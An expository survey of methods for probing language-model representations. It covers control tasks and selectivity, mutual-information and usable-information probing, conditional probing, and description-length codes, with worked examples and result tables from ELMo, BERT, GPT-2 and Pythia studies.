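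The number of weights does not predict these results. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the network with 10 hidden units has 10,690 weights, not counting offsets, which is less than a quarter of the linear probe's 46,080. Yet the network reached 80.6% on the control task and the linear probe reached 71.2%. A rank-10 linear probe written as two factors also has 10,690 weights, but it reached only 64.0%. It differs from the network only in lacking the non-linear step between the two matrices.

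Linear probes have also proved more selective in newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models across six languages for inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for the lexeme, the dictionary word a form belongs to. For both properties, linear probes were on average more selective than networks with 64 hidden units. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1.

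For lexemes, however, selectivity stayed close to zero even in early layers, where accuracy was high. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme ("walked" belongs to "walk"), so the real task also consists largely of memorising words. Selectivity should therefore be low however well a model encodes lexemes.

The networks predicted dependency edges more accurately than the bilinear probe, scoring 92.3% and 93.9% against its 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract, and accept that a researcher might prefer a network for this task. But the network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on the real dependency edges, so its selectivity was negative.

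Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia models for the length of a word's dependency arc and its depth in the dependency tree, and found negative selectivity for both properties at all 19 training checkpoints. They explain that a linear probe can easily recover the word from the hidden state, whereas length and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. A negative value therefore does not show that the property is missing. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the models trained.

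### Regularised probes and low-capacity probes

Hewitt and Liang compared several ways of restraining a probe, some of which act on its capacity and some on its bias.

| Restraint | Acts on | Values tried | Effect on selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rank or hidden size | Capacity | 2 to 45 (parts of speech), 5 to 100 (dependency edges) | Rose at little cost in accuracy |
| Weight decay | Bias | 0.01 to 10 | Rose at some strengths, most clearly on dependency edges |
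| Dropout | Bias | 20% to 80% | Rose for linear and bilinear probes, but not consistently for networks |
| Early stopping | Bias | 1,500 to 50,000 steps | Little change on parts of speech, a rise for networks on dependency edges |
| Less training data | Neither the family nor the penalty | 4,000 or 400 of 39,832 sentences | Rose on parts of speech, but accuracy fell sharply on dependency edges |

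Dropout was the most popular way to regularise a probe at the time. With 40% dropout, both part-of-speech networks memorised slightly more than without it. So a regularised probe does not necessarily have low capacity, and it may not even be biased against memorising. Weight decay did lower the control accuracy of the one-hidden-layer dependency network, from 93.0% to 84.3%, without changing its capacity.

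Dropout probably fails to stop a probe from memorising word types because it is designed to prevent overfitting, where accuracy is higher on training data than on new data. Memorising word types creates no such gap, because the label learned for "dog" is still correct when the word appears in a new sentence.

The wider deep learning literature is also divided on what regularisation does. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) describes dropout and weight decay as restricting a network to a simpler part of its hypothesis space. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks easily fit random labels, and that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling error on new data. The dropout results for network probes fit the 2016 account better.

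The weight-decay result confirms that control accuracy depends on training as well as capacity. The length of training can also affect control accuracy. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) reported that a network probe on the language model RoBERTa scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task. They considered this selectivity of 33 points in line with that of accepted probes. But they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the part-of-speech probe. If random labels take longer to learn, some of the 33 points come from stopping the control probe too early.

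Training on less data raises selectivity partly because a smaller corpus contains fewer word types, so more of the held-out words have control labels that the probe could not have learned. If the smaller corpus covered 80% of the held-out tokens, no probe could score much above 80% on the control task. On the linguistic task, however, a probe can often tag an unfamiliar word correctly from its hidden state. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the linguistic task also needs fewer examples than the control task. That may well be true, but the rise in selectivity does not distinguish between the two explanations.

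They also write that their chosen settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases. The bilinear probe is an exception, as its selectivity was 16.7 under dropout and 7.9 under the chosen weight decay. Weight decay raised this probe's control accuracy by 0.7 points, so it did not reduce memorisation. Selectivity improved only because linguistic accuracy rose by 2.0 points. Differences this small may be noise, since another table in the article gives the default bilinear probe 89.7% on the same layer instead of 89.0%.

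A larger comparison partly supports limiting the probe. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained neural network probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings. By both selectivity and a rival criterion, smaller probes were generally better, and a small amount of weight decay helped. However, stopping training before about 24,000 steps could make a probe worse.

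### Different errors at the same accuracy

The linear probe and the one-hidden-layer network differ by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, but they make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each and examined their combined errors. The network outperformed the linear probe most at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the Penn Treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. The linear probe tended to label such words as nouns.

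The linear probe was much better than the network at recognising singular proper nouns. The treebank tags "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as singular, but the network often labelled it plural, as it did "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." and the company name "Dataproducts". Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network detected separately that a word looked plural and that it was a name, then combined the two. If so, its answers reflect a distinction that the network itself constructed, and are less reliable evidence of what ELMo encodes.

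They offer this as a hypothesis, and linearity alone does not explain why the linear probe avoided the error. Suppose that one direction in the hidden states gives P = 1 for words that look plural and −1 for others, and another gives Q = 1 for names and −1 for others. A linear probe can then use these scores:

| Tag | Score |
|---|---|
| Singular common noun | −P − Q |
| Plural common noun | P − Q |
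| Singular proper noun | −P + Q |
| Plural proper noun | P + Q |

The tag that matches both features always scores highest, so a linear probe could combine the features and mislabel "Systems" in the same way.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, draw the opposite conclusion from the plural names. They argue that a more accurate probe misleads researchers less often overall, so they should use the best probe available. This argument has little force for parts of speech, where the accuracies are nearly equal, at 97.2% and 97.3%. The errors with adjectives do not favour either side, because the network may have extracted information that ELMo encodes non-linearly, or it may have memorised which words tend to be adjectives. Comparing the probes only on words absent from their training data would help to decide, because a probe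 cannot have memorised labels for words it never saw.

### Whether control accuracy measures the probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object that control tasks remove ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the control task differs from the real one in more than whether its labels are meaningful. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorising at all, since people memorise much of their language. People do, but probing aims to find out what the language model has learned, and a label that the probe memorised from its own training data is not evidence of that.

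They also observe that a lookup table with no trained weights is the best possible solution to a control task. It returns the label that a word had in the training data and assigns the most common label to new words. But the table receives the word itself, whereas a probe must identify the word from a hidden state. Control accuracy therefore depends both on how many labels the probe can store and on how easily the representation lets it identify words.

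Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) demonstrated this dependence in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a linear probe and a network probe on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. They also tested prompting, in which they placed 200 trainable vectors before the input and had the frozen model predict the tag as its next token. Each cell gives part-of-speech accuracy / control accuracy.

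| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 / 48.75 | 38.84 / 35.76 |
| Network probe | 94.01 / 69.58 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 13.14 / 7.66 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. On the random model it learns almost nothing, scoring barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common part of speech. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe's expressive power. Results from the two ordinary probes support this conclusion, because control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the network when the model's parameters changed but the probe's design and the random labels stayed the same.

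Two features of the experiment limit how much it shows about probe capacity. Prompting changes the hidden states, so it is not a probe on frozen vectors and may fail on a random model for different reasons than a probe would. The linear probe also used only GPT-2's last layer, while the network used a learned mixture of all 12, so the gap between their control accuracies may come partly from their different inputs.

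Random weights do not always lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang tested an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained, context-free word vectors. A linear probe on its outputs reached 75.7% on the control task and a neural-network probe reached 95.5%, both higher than on ELMo's first layer. The untrained network apparently left word identity easy to find, whereas Li and colleagues had also reset the word vectors. Wang and colleagues found that control scores on their Pythia models were almost the same at the first training step, when the weights were still nearly random, as at the last. They trained linear probes for ten passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for one. Some of the fall on random GPT-2 may therefore reflect slower learning by the probe, though the models and datasets also differed.

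### Selectivity as a joint property

Hewitt and Liang's own account allows the representation to affect control accuracy. Hewitt's blog post defines selectivity for a probe family on a given representation, and it uses differences in selectivity between ELMo's layers as evidence of how easily probes can find word identity in each. That inference would make no sense if control accuracy depended on the probe alone. Li and colleagues' result therefore contradicts a stricter claim, that the probe alone accounts for control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang invited that reading by writing that only the probe itself can learn a control task. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, still adopts it, attributing any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity.

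The joint reading is a good answer when researchers compare probes on the same representation. The linear probe and the network received identical ELMo vectors, so the difference between 71.2% and 92.8% must come from the probes and their training. The joint reading is a weaker answer when researchers compare representations, because low control accuracy may then mean only that words are hard to identify, which is little evidence of how well the hidden states encode parts of speech. Hewitt acknowledges that comparing ELMo's layers reopens but does not settle the question of which one represents parts of speech better. For the same reason, no fixed level of selectivity can show that a probe is simple enough for every model.

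A control task also tests for only one kind of shortcut, so researchers have to know which shortcut to look for before they can build the test. Hewitt and Liang's version concerns word identity, but a probe can exploit other features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe might do well just by identifying the position. One of its control tasks therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label.

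*Conditional probing* (2021) more directly discounts information that researchers consider trivial. One probe receives a baseline vector with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another receives the baseline and the hidden state together. If the baseline already identifies the word, a hidden state that only identifies the word does not help the second probe. The difference in performance estimates what the hidden state adds to the baseline, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

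## The case for using the most accurate probe

Hewitt and Liang tried to separate what a hidden state encodes from what the probe learns by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject that separation. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property, which is how many bits of information one provides about the other. They therefore recommend using the best available probe, however complex.

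### A lower bound on mutual information

Write T for a word's label and R for its hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who knows only how common each label is. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who also has the hidden state and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

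Perfect use would require the true probabilities p(t | r), which nobody knows. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q(t | r), and researchers can measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t | r). Each term of that average splits in two:

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)].

The first part averages to H(T | R). The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones and is never negative. Therefore

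I(T; R) = H(T) − cross-entropy + divergence ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

A better probe has a smaller divergence and gives a tighter bound. Capping the probe's rank removes functions from the family, so the best remaining probe cannot give a tighter bound and may give a looser one.

That last step applies to the best probe in each family, which training on a small corpus may not find. A smaller or regularised probe can then have lower cross-entropy on new data. The argument therefore supports using the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, regardless of its complexity.

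### BERT against vectors without context

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the method to a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. They did the same for two baselines, fastText and one-hot vectors, and defined the gain as BERT's advantage over a baseline. The table gives cross-entropies in bits for four of the languages, with the gain over fastText also shown as a share of the label entropy.

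| Task and language | Label entropy | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Parts of speech: Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Parts of speech: Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 (−3.5%) |
| Parts of speech: Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Arc labels: English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
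| Arc labels: Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Arc labels: Tamil | 3.78 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2.44 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Arc labels: Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

In English, BERT's vectors thus hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about parts of speech. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of the 11 languages, with the largest gain in Korean. On arc labelling, it beat fastText in all 11, but by less than 5% in five of them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that the word alone is usually enough to determine its part of speech, and that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

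The percentages understate BERT's advantage because they are fractions of all the uncertainty about the label, most of which fastText already removes. On English arc labels, BERT cut the uncertainty that fastText left by more than half, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The negative gains are a more serious problem. If BERT's vector for a word identifies that word, it must hold at least as much information as the word's fastText vector, so the true gain cannot be below zero. In Turkish, then, the BERT probe's divergence must exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. A one-hot vector also identifies the word exactly and should in principle be at least as informative as fastText, yet its cross-entropy was higher in every language on both tasks. A probe on one-hot vectors learns nothing about words missing from its training data, whereas fastText can relate a new word to known ones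 by its spelling. These estimates therefore reflect how easily a probe learns from a limited corpus as well as how much information the vectors hold. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also attribute the negative gains to limited data, and they call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

### An answer known in advance

The data-processing inequality creates a deeper difficulty. BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about a label than the sentence S they come from. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the inequality also holds in the other direction, so the two amounts are equal:

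I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept that, under their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. With perfect probes, the gain over a word-level baseline would measure how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a label once the word is known. This amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any model that preserves all the information in its input.

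They called their uniqueness assumption mild because sentences are countable and the space of possible vectors is not. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the GPT design, where each position receives only the text up to that point. If the initial weights are random, different prompts have different final-token states with probability one after any finite number of training steps. The proof does not cover BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word. The researchers also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts and found no two with the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits.

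The theorem also holds for untrained models. An untrained decoder's final state therefore has the same mutual information with any property of the prompt as a trained decoder's, so mutual information cannot detect what training contributes. A decoder's hidden state for an individual word holds only as much information as the text up to and including that word. In "love is blind", for example, the hidden state of "love" cannot depend on "is blind". This amount of information also depends on the language and not on the model.

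Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. But their own method of recovering prompts shows that the presence of information implies little about whether a probe can access it. At each position, the method runs candidate tokens through the language model until one reproduces the observed hidden state. An ordinary probe cannot search this way because it has no copy of the model. Given the hidden states at every position, the method recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

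### The encrypted message

Critics accept the theorem but reject the definition. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

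In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and three co-authors apply the example to language models. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but decryption makes the text more useful to the reader, and BERT may do the same for a sentence. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, add that mutual information ignores how many labelled examples a probe needs. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concede that optimising only for performance reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation, and propose weighing accuracy against complexity instead.

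Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the earlier equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + divergence.

A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the task well. The uniqueness assumption makes this reply stronger than Zhu and Rudzicz claim. If two models' representations both preserve the sentence, I(T; R) is the same for both, so their cross-entropies can differ only because of the divergence, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat as estimation error.

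Zhu and Rudzicz are less convincing when they argue that selectivity and the gain are nearly equivalent. Their derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the hidden state, but the word determines its control label and hidden states encode the word, which is why probes can learn control tasks. Across the settings they tried, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.

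### Usable information

Xu and colleagues keep the form of mutual information but restrict the predictor. The researcher chooses a probe family V, and the remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member can reach:

H_V(T | R) = the minimum of the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over all q in V.

(Strictly this is an infimum, since some families only approach it.) The usable information, or V-information, is then

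I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy among members that ignore R. When V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear probes, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out, it is a lower bound on mutual information. A linear probe's score can therefore serve as a loose bound on mutual information or as a direct estimate of linearly usable information.

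Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A word is a noun if they are equal and a verb if they differ. The mutual information between the hidden state and the part of speech is 1 bit. But no linear probe on a and b can do better than giving each label a probability of one half, which has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer adds the product ab as a third number, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

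The definition of usable information now includes capacity. If V also limits the weights so that one label's score can exceed the other's by at most 2, the correct label gets a probability of at most 88.1%, and the usable information falls from 1 bit to 0.82. A finite penalty on the weights would leave it at 1 bit, because every function stays in V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes what a learner can use as depending on the predictor's inductive biases as well as its expressiveness. Inductive biases affect the quantity that Xu and colleagues define only when they are hard constraints on V.

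*Conditional probing* treats the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and this choice must be justified on grounds outside the theory. Researchers would then use a linear probe to test for linear encoding rather than to guard against memorising. Information that the probe gains by identifying words and learning their usual tags also counts as usable.

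The theory has no rule for choosing a probe family, and the choice can reverse a comparison between representations. Suppose a second representation contains only a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. Linear probes and networks can both extract 0.53 bits from it. Linear probes extract less than that from a and b, but a network with a hidden layer can extract the full bit.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for families with more capacity. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the data, a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size. This limit probably matters little for grammatical labels,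 which carry only about three to five bits.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a hidden state's score can be misleading when the probe family is limited. Suppose a hidden state encodes part of speech only for words that are ambiguous on their own. It would score below a plain word vector, since most words are unambiguous, even though it adds information the word vector lacks. If the hidden state identifies the word, its mutual information with part of speech cannot be lower than the word vector's. But a linear probe may be unable to extract the word from the hidden state.

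Conditional probing avoids the problem, because both of its probes receive the baseline B. Measured in cross-entropy, it estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

Hewitt and his co-authors applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using its context-free input layer as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits. Here the probe predicts a word's dependency label from that word's vector alone.

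| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer does better on parts of speech partly because word identity is easier to find there, and the results support this. Conditioning on the word halves the first layer's advantage for the 17 tags and reduces it to 0.01 bits for the English ones. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 contextual layers, subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not available from the word itself persisted into much later layers.

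### Bias and limited data

Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, which in general takes unlimited data to find. With a finite corpus, inductive bias affects the estimate. For example, the two representations that mark nouns and verbs at ±1 and at ±0.01 both contain 1 bit of linearly usable information. Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, the probe has a single weight w, and training minimises the summed logarithmic loss plus a penalty of ½w². With 1,000 words, the probe extracts 0.99 bits from the first representation and 0.03 from the second. With a million words, it extracts 1.00 and 0.95. The penalty does not change the usable information, but on the smaller corpus it makes the estimate for the second representation far too low.

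Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build this dependence into a new measure, Bayesian mutual information. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with a prior over its weights and updates it on the labelled data. The measure is how much access to the representation lowers the agent's cross-entropy on new data. It can be negative. Suppose a binary feature is unrelated to a binary label, but the agent initially assigns probability ⅔ to their matching. Using the feature raises its cross-entropy from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits.

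As data accumulate, the measure converges under certain conditions to the usable information of the family V that contains every weight setting with a prior above zero. Enough data can overcome a low prior on a setting, but not a prior of zero. This makes the difference between bias and capacity precise.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested the measure on Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets ranging from one example to the whole corpus. When data were scarce, vectors from BERT and similar models gave negative information about English arc labels, meaning that the probe did worse with them than by relying on label frequencies. FastText vectors gave positive information even then. The researchers attribute the negative results to overfitting, since the vectors have many dimensions and the prior was weak. Using the single most probable weight setting instead of averaging over all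 plausible ones may also have contributed, because it tends to make a probe overconfident. With more data, the information about parts of speech nearly levelled off in every language but Marathi. The information about arc labels was still rising at the full size of the corpora, so the choice of prior may still influence comparisons on that task.

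## The case for charging a probe for how hard its rule is to learn

Neither mutual information nor a probe's final accuracy shows how many labelled words the probe needed to find its rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that does depend on this effort, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to convey the probe. Because a complicated rule makes the message longer, researchers can use a large probe without restricting it first.

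### A sender and a receiver

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden state of every word in a corpus, but only the sender has the labels, which she wants to transmit in as few bits as possible. If both also had the same trained probe, she could base her code on its probabilities. A label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. The message length would be the probe's summed cross-entropy.

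But the receiver cannot train that probe, because training requires the labels. The sender must therefore send the probe as well, and the description length includes both the probe and the labels. Without a probe, the sender could treat all K possible labels as equally likely and send n labels in n log₂ K bits.

Voita and Titov note that, as with cross-entropy alone, the average saving over a code based only on label frequencies cannot exceed the mutual information. But the message can still be long when mutual information is high, because the rule that links hidden states to labels may take many bits to convey.

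### Sending the weights

The obvious method, sending the probe's weights and then the labels, would be very wasteful for Voita and Titov's main probe. That network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and, on ELMo's vectors, about 2.07 million weights, which take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. The uniform code for all 950,028 training labels in the Penn Treebank takes only 5.2 million bits.

The variational code saves bits by sending each weight no more precisely than necessary. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β over the weights instead of a single setting, and the total length is

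KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −∑ log₂ p(tᵢ | hᵢ) over weights drawn from β.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, is the description length of the weights, and the second is the description length of the labels. Training minimises their sum.

The first term is larger when a weight must be precise or when the prior makes its value unlikely. Suppose the prior α for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data provide no information about the weight, β stays equal to α and the weight adds no bits. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits, and moving the mean to 10 while keeping the standard deviation at 0.1 raises it to 74.7.

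Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so training tends to select much smaller networks than the probe family allows. The code length of the weights therefore reflects a bias rather than a limit on capacity.

### Sending the labels in blocks

The online code, also known as the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They then proceed as follows:

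1. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both people train the probe on that block. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so they get the same probe.
3. The sender uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both people retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until none remain.

Suppose there are four classes and 40 labels, in blocks of 10, 10 and 20. The first block takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits to encode, whatever the representation. A probe trained on those 10 labels gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.5 with one representation and 0.3 with another. After training on 20 labels, both probes give the correct label a probability of 0.9.

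| Block | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–10, uniform code | 20.0 bits | 20.0 bits |
| Labels 11–20 | 10.0 bits | 17.4 bits |
| Labels 21–40 | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Total | 33.0 bits | 40.4 bits |

The final probes are equally accurate, but the second representation has a longer code because its probe needed more labels to learn the rule.

Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's cross-entropy on all the data from the length of the online code, and treat the difference as the number of bits needed to describe the model. If the final probe gives each of the 40 correct labels a probability of 0.9, its total cross-entropy is 6.1 bits. The model then accounts for 27.0 bits with the first representation and 34.3 with the second.

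This interpretation was long only a heuristic, since the message encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. When the trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured with a code suited to the training algorithm. Many probes do not fit their training labels this well. For example, ELMo's embedding layer gives "love" the same vector in every sentence, so no probe on that layer can correctly label it as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

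### ELMo's embedding layer

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which every word type has a random tag. The embedding layer gave the most surprising result.

| Embedding layer, main probe | Parts of speech | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational code | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| Online code | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |

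Going by accuracy, the embeddings seem to encode random tags better than real ones. The control task has an advantage here, because its tags never depend on the sentence. Yet the variational code for the random tags is 64% longer. (Both contextual layers have shorter codes for parts of speech than the embedding layer does.)

Pruning shows that much of the extra length comes from the larger network kept for the control task. The variational probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training for parts of speech, it kept 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 units. For the control task, it kept 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 units. Not counting offsets, that is about 17,000 weights for the real tags and 127,000 for the random ones. This difference in size emerged from training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for probes small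 enough to separate the two tasks.

Some of the gap is unavoidable. Random tags have no pattern across words, so the message must convey a separate tag for each word type. With 40,000 word types and 4 bits per tag, it would need at least 160 kilobits on average, however well the representation encodes grammar. Real tags can take fewer bits if similar words have nearby embeddings, because the receiver's probe can then predict the tags of words it was not trained on. The short code for parts of speech is therefore evidence of structure in the embeddings, while the control task's code is long mostly because its tags are random.

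### Ten probe designs

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. The table gives the range of results on the embedding layer.

| Measure | Parts of speech | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5–93.7% | 92.7–97.2% |
| Variational code | 159–163 kilobits | 254–336 kilobits |
| Online code | 163–173 kilobits | 275–438 kilobits |

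Accuracy was higher on the control task than on part-of-speech tagging in all but two of the ten designs, the two with 50 units per layer. Both codes were shorter for part-of-speech tagging in all ten. Voita and Titov conclude that description length, unlike accuracy, does not require a search for the right probe.

Their results support this for the ranking of the two tasks and the length of the part-of-speech code. The control code is much less stable. Its online length rose from 275 kilobits with one layer of 1,000 units to 438 with one layer of 50, probably because the small network could not store so many arbitrary tags. Description length therefore depends on capacity when the probe has too little for the task. The ten designs also included no linear probe.

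Researchers still use the online code, often alongside other measures. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer reveal if the answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. They reported the online code together with mutual information, which they considered prone to overfitting because it does not control for complexity. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the code with control tasks to probe a model that forecasts time series. A probe passes only if it compresses the real labels but not random ones.

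### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues object that description length can rank the same representations differently on datasets of different sizes. They plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labelled examples it trained on. The usual test of a probe measures the height of this curve at one dataset size, and mutual information depends on its height with unlimited data. The online code measures the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, the ranking by area can change as the dataset grows.

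Their theoretical example uses inputs made of d random bits. The label is 1 if a fixed but unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The example compares two representations, the raw input and a noisy copy of the label that is wrong with probability α. A probe on the noisy copy can do as well as it ever will from the start, but it can never be perfect. A probe on the raw input can only guess at first, but after about d examples it can identify the subset by solving a system of linear equations.

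Let d = 20 and α = 0.1. The noisy copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each label. With the raw bits, an ideal learner that starts with no preference among the subsets needs 20 bits in total.

| Examples | Noisy copy | Raw bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.1 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 46.9 bits | 20 bits |

With 30 examples, the noisy copy has the shorter code, even though the learner with the raw bits has almost certainly found the exact rule by then. With 100 examples, the raw bits have the shorter code. The result also depends on the learner. A linear probe cannot express this rule, so the noisy copy would have the shorter code at every dataset size.

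The same reversal occurs in real data. When Whitney and colleagues probed ELMo for parts of speech, the embedding layer's code was 12% shorter than the first contextual layer's with 461 examples, but 76% longer with 474,838. They found a similar reversal between two other representations in an experiment on images of handwritten digits.

They propose two replacements, both of which require the researcher to choose a target loss ε that counts as solving the task:

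- **Surplus description length** adds up the amount by which the expected loss exceeds ε at each dataset size, over an unlimited supply of data.
- **ε sample complexity** is the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss is at most ε.

Neither measure depends on the size of the available dataset, except that a small dataset may give only a lower bound. With ε = 0.1 on the ELMo task, no layer reached the target with 461 examples. With the larger dataset, the first contextual layer reached it after about 238,000 examples, while the embedding layer had not reached it after 474,838.

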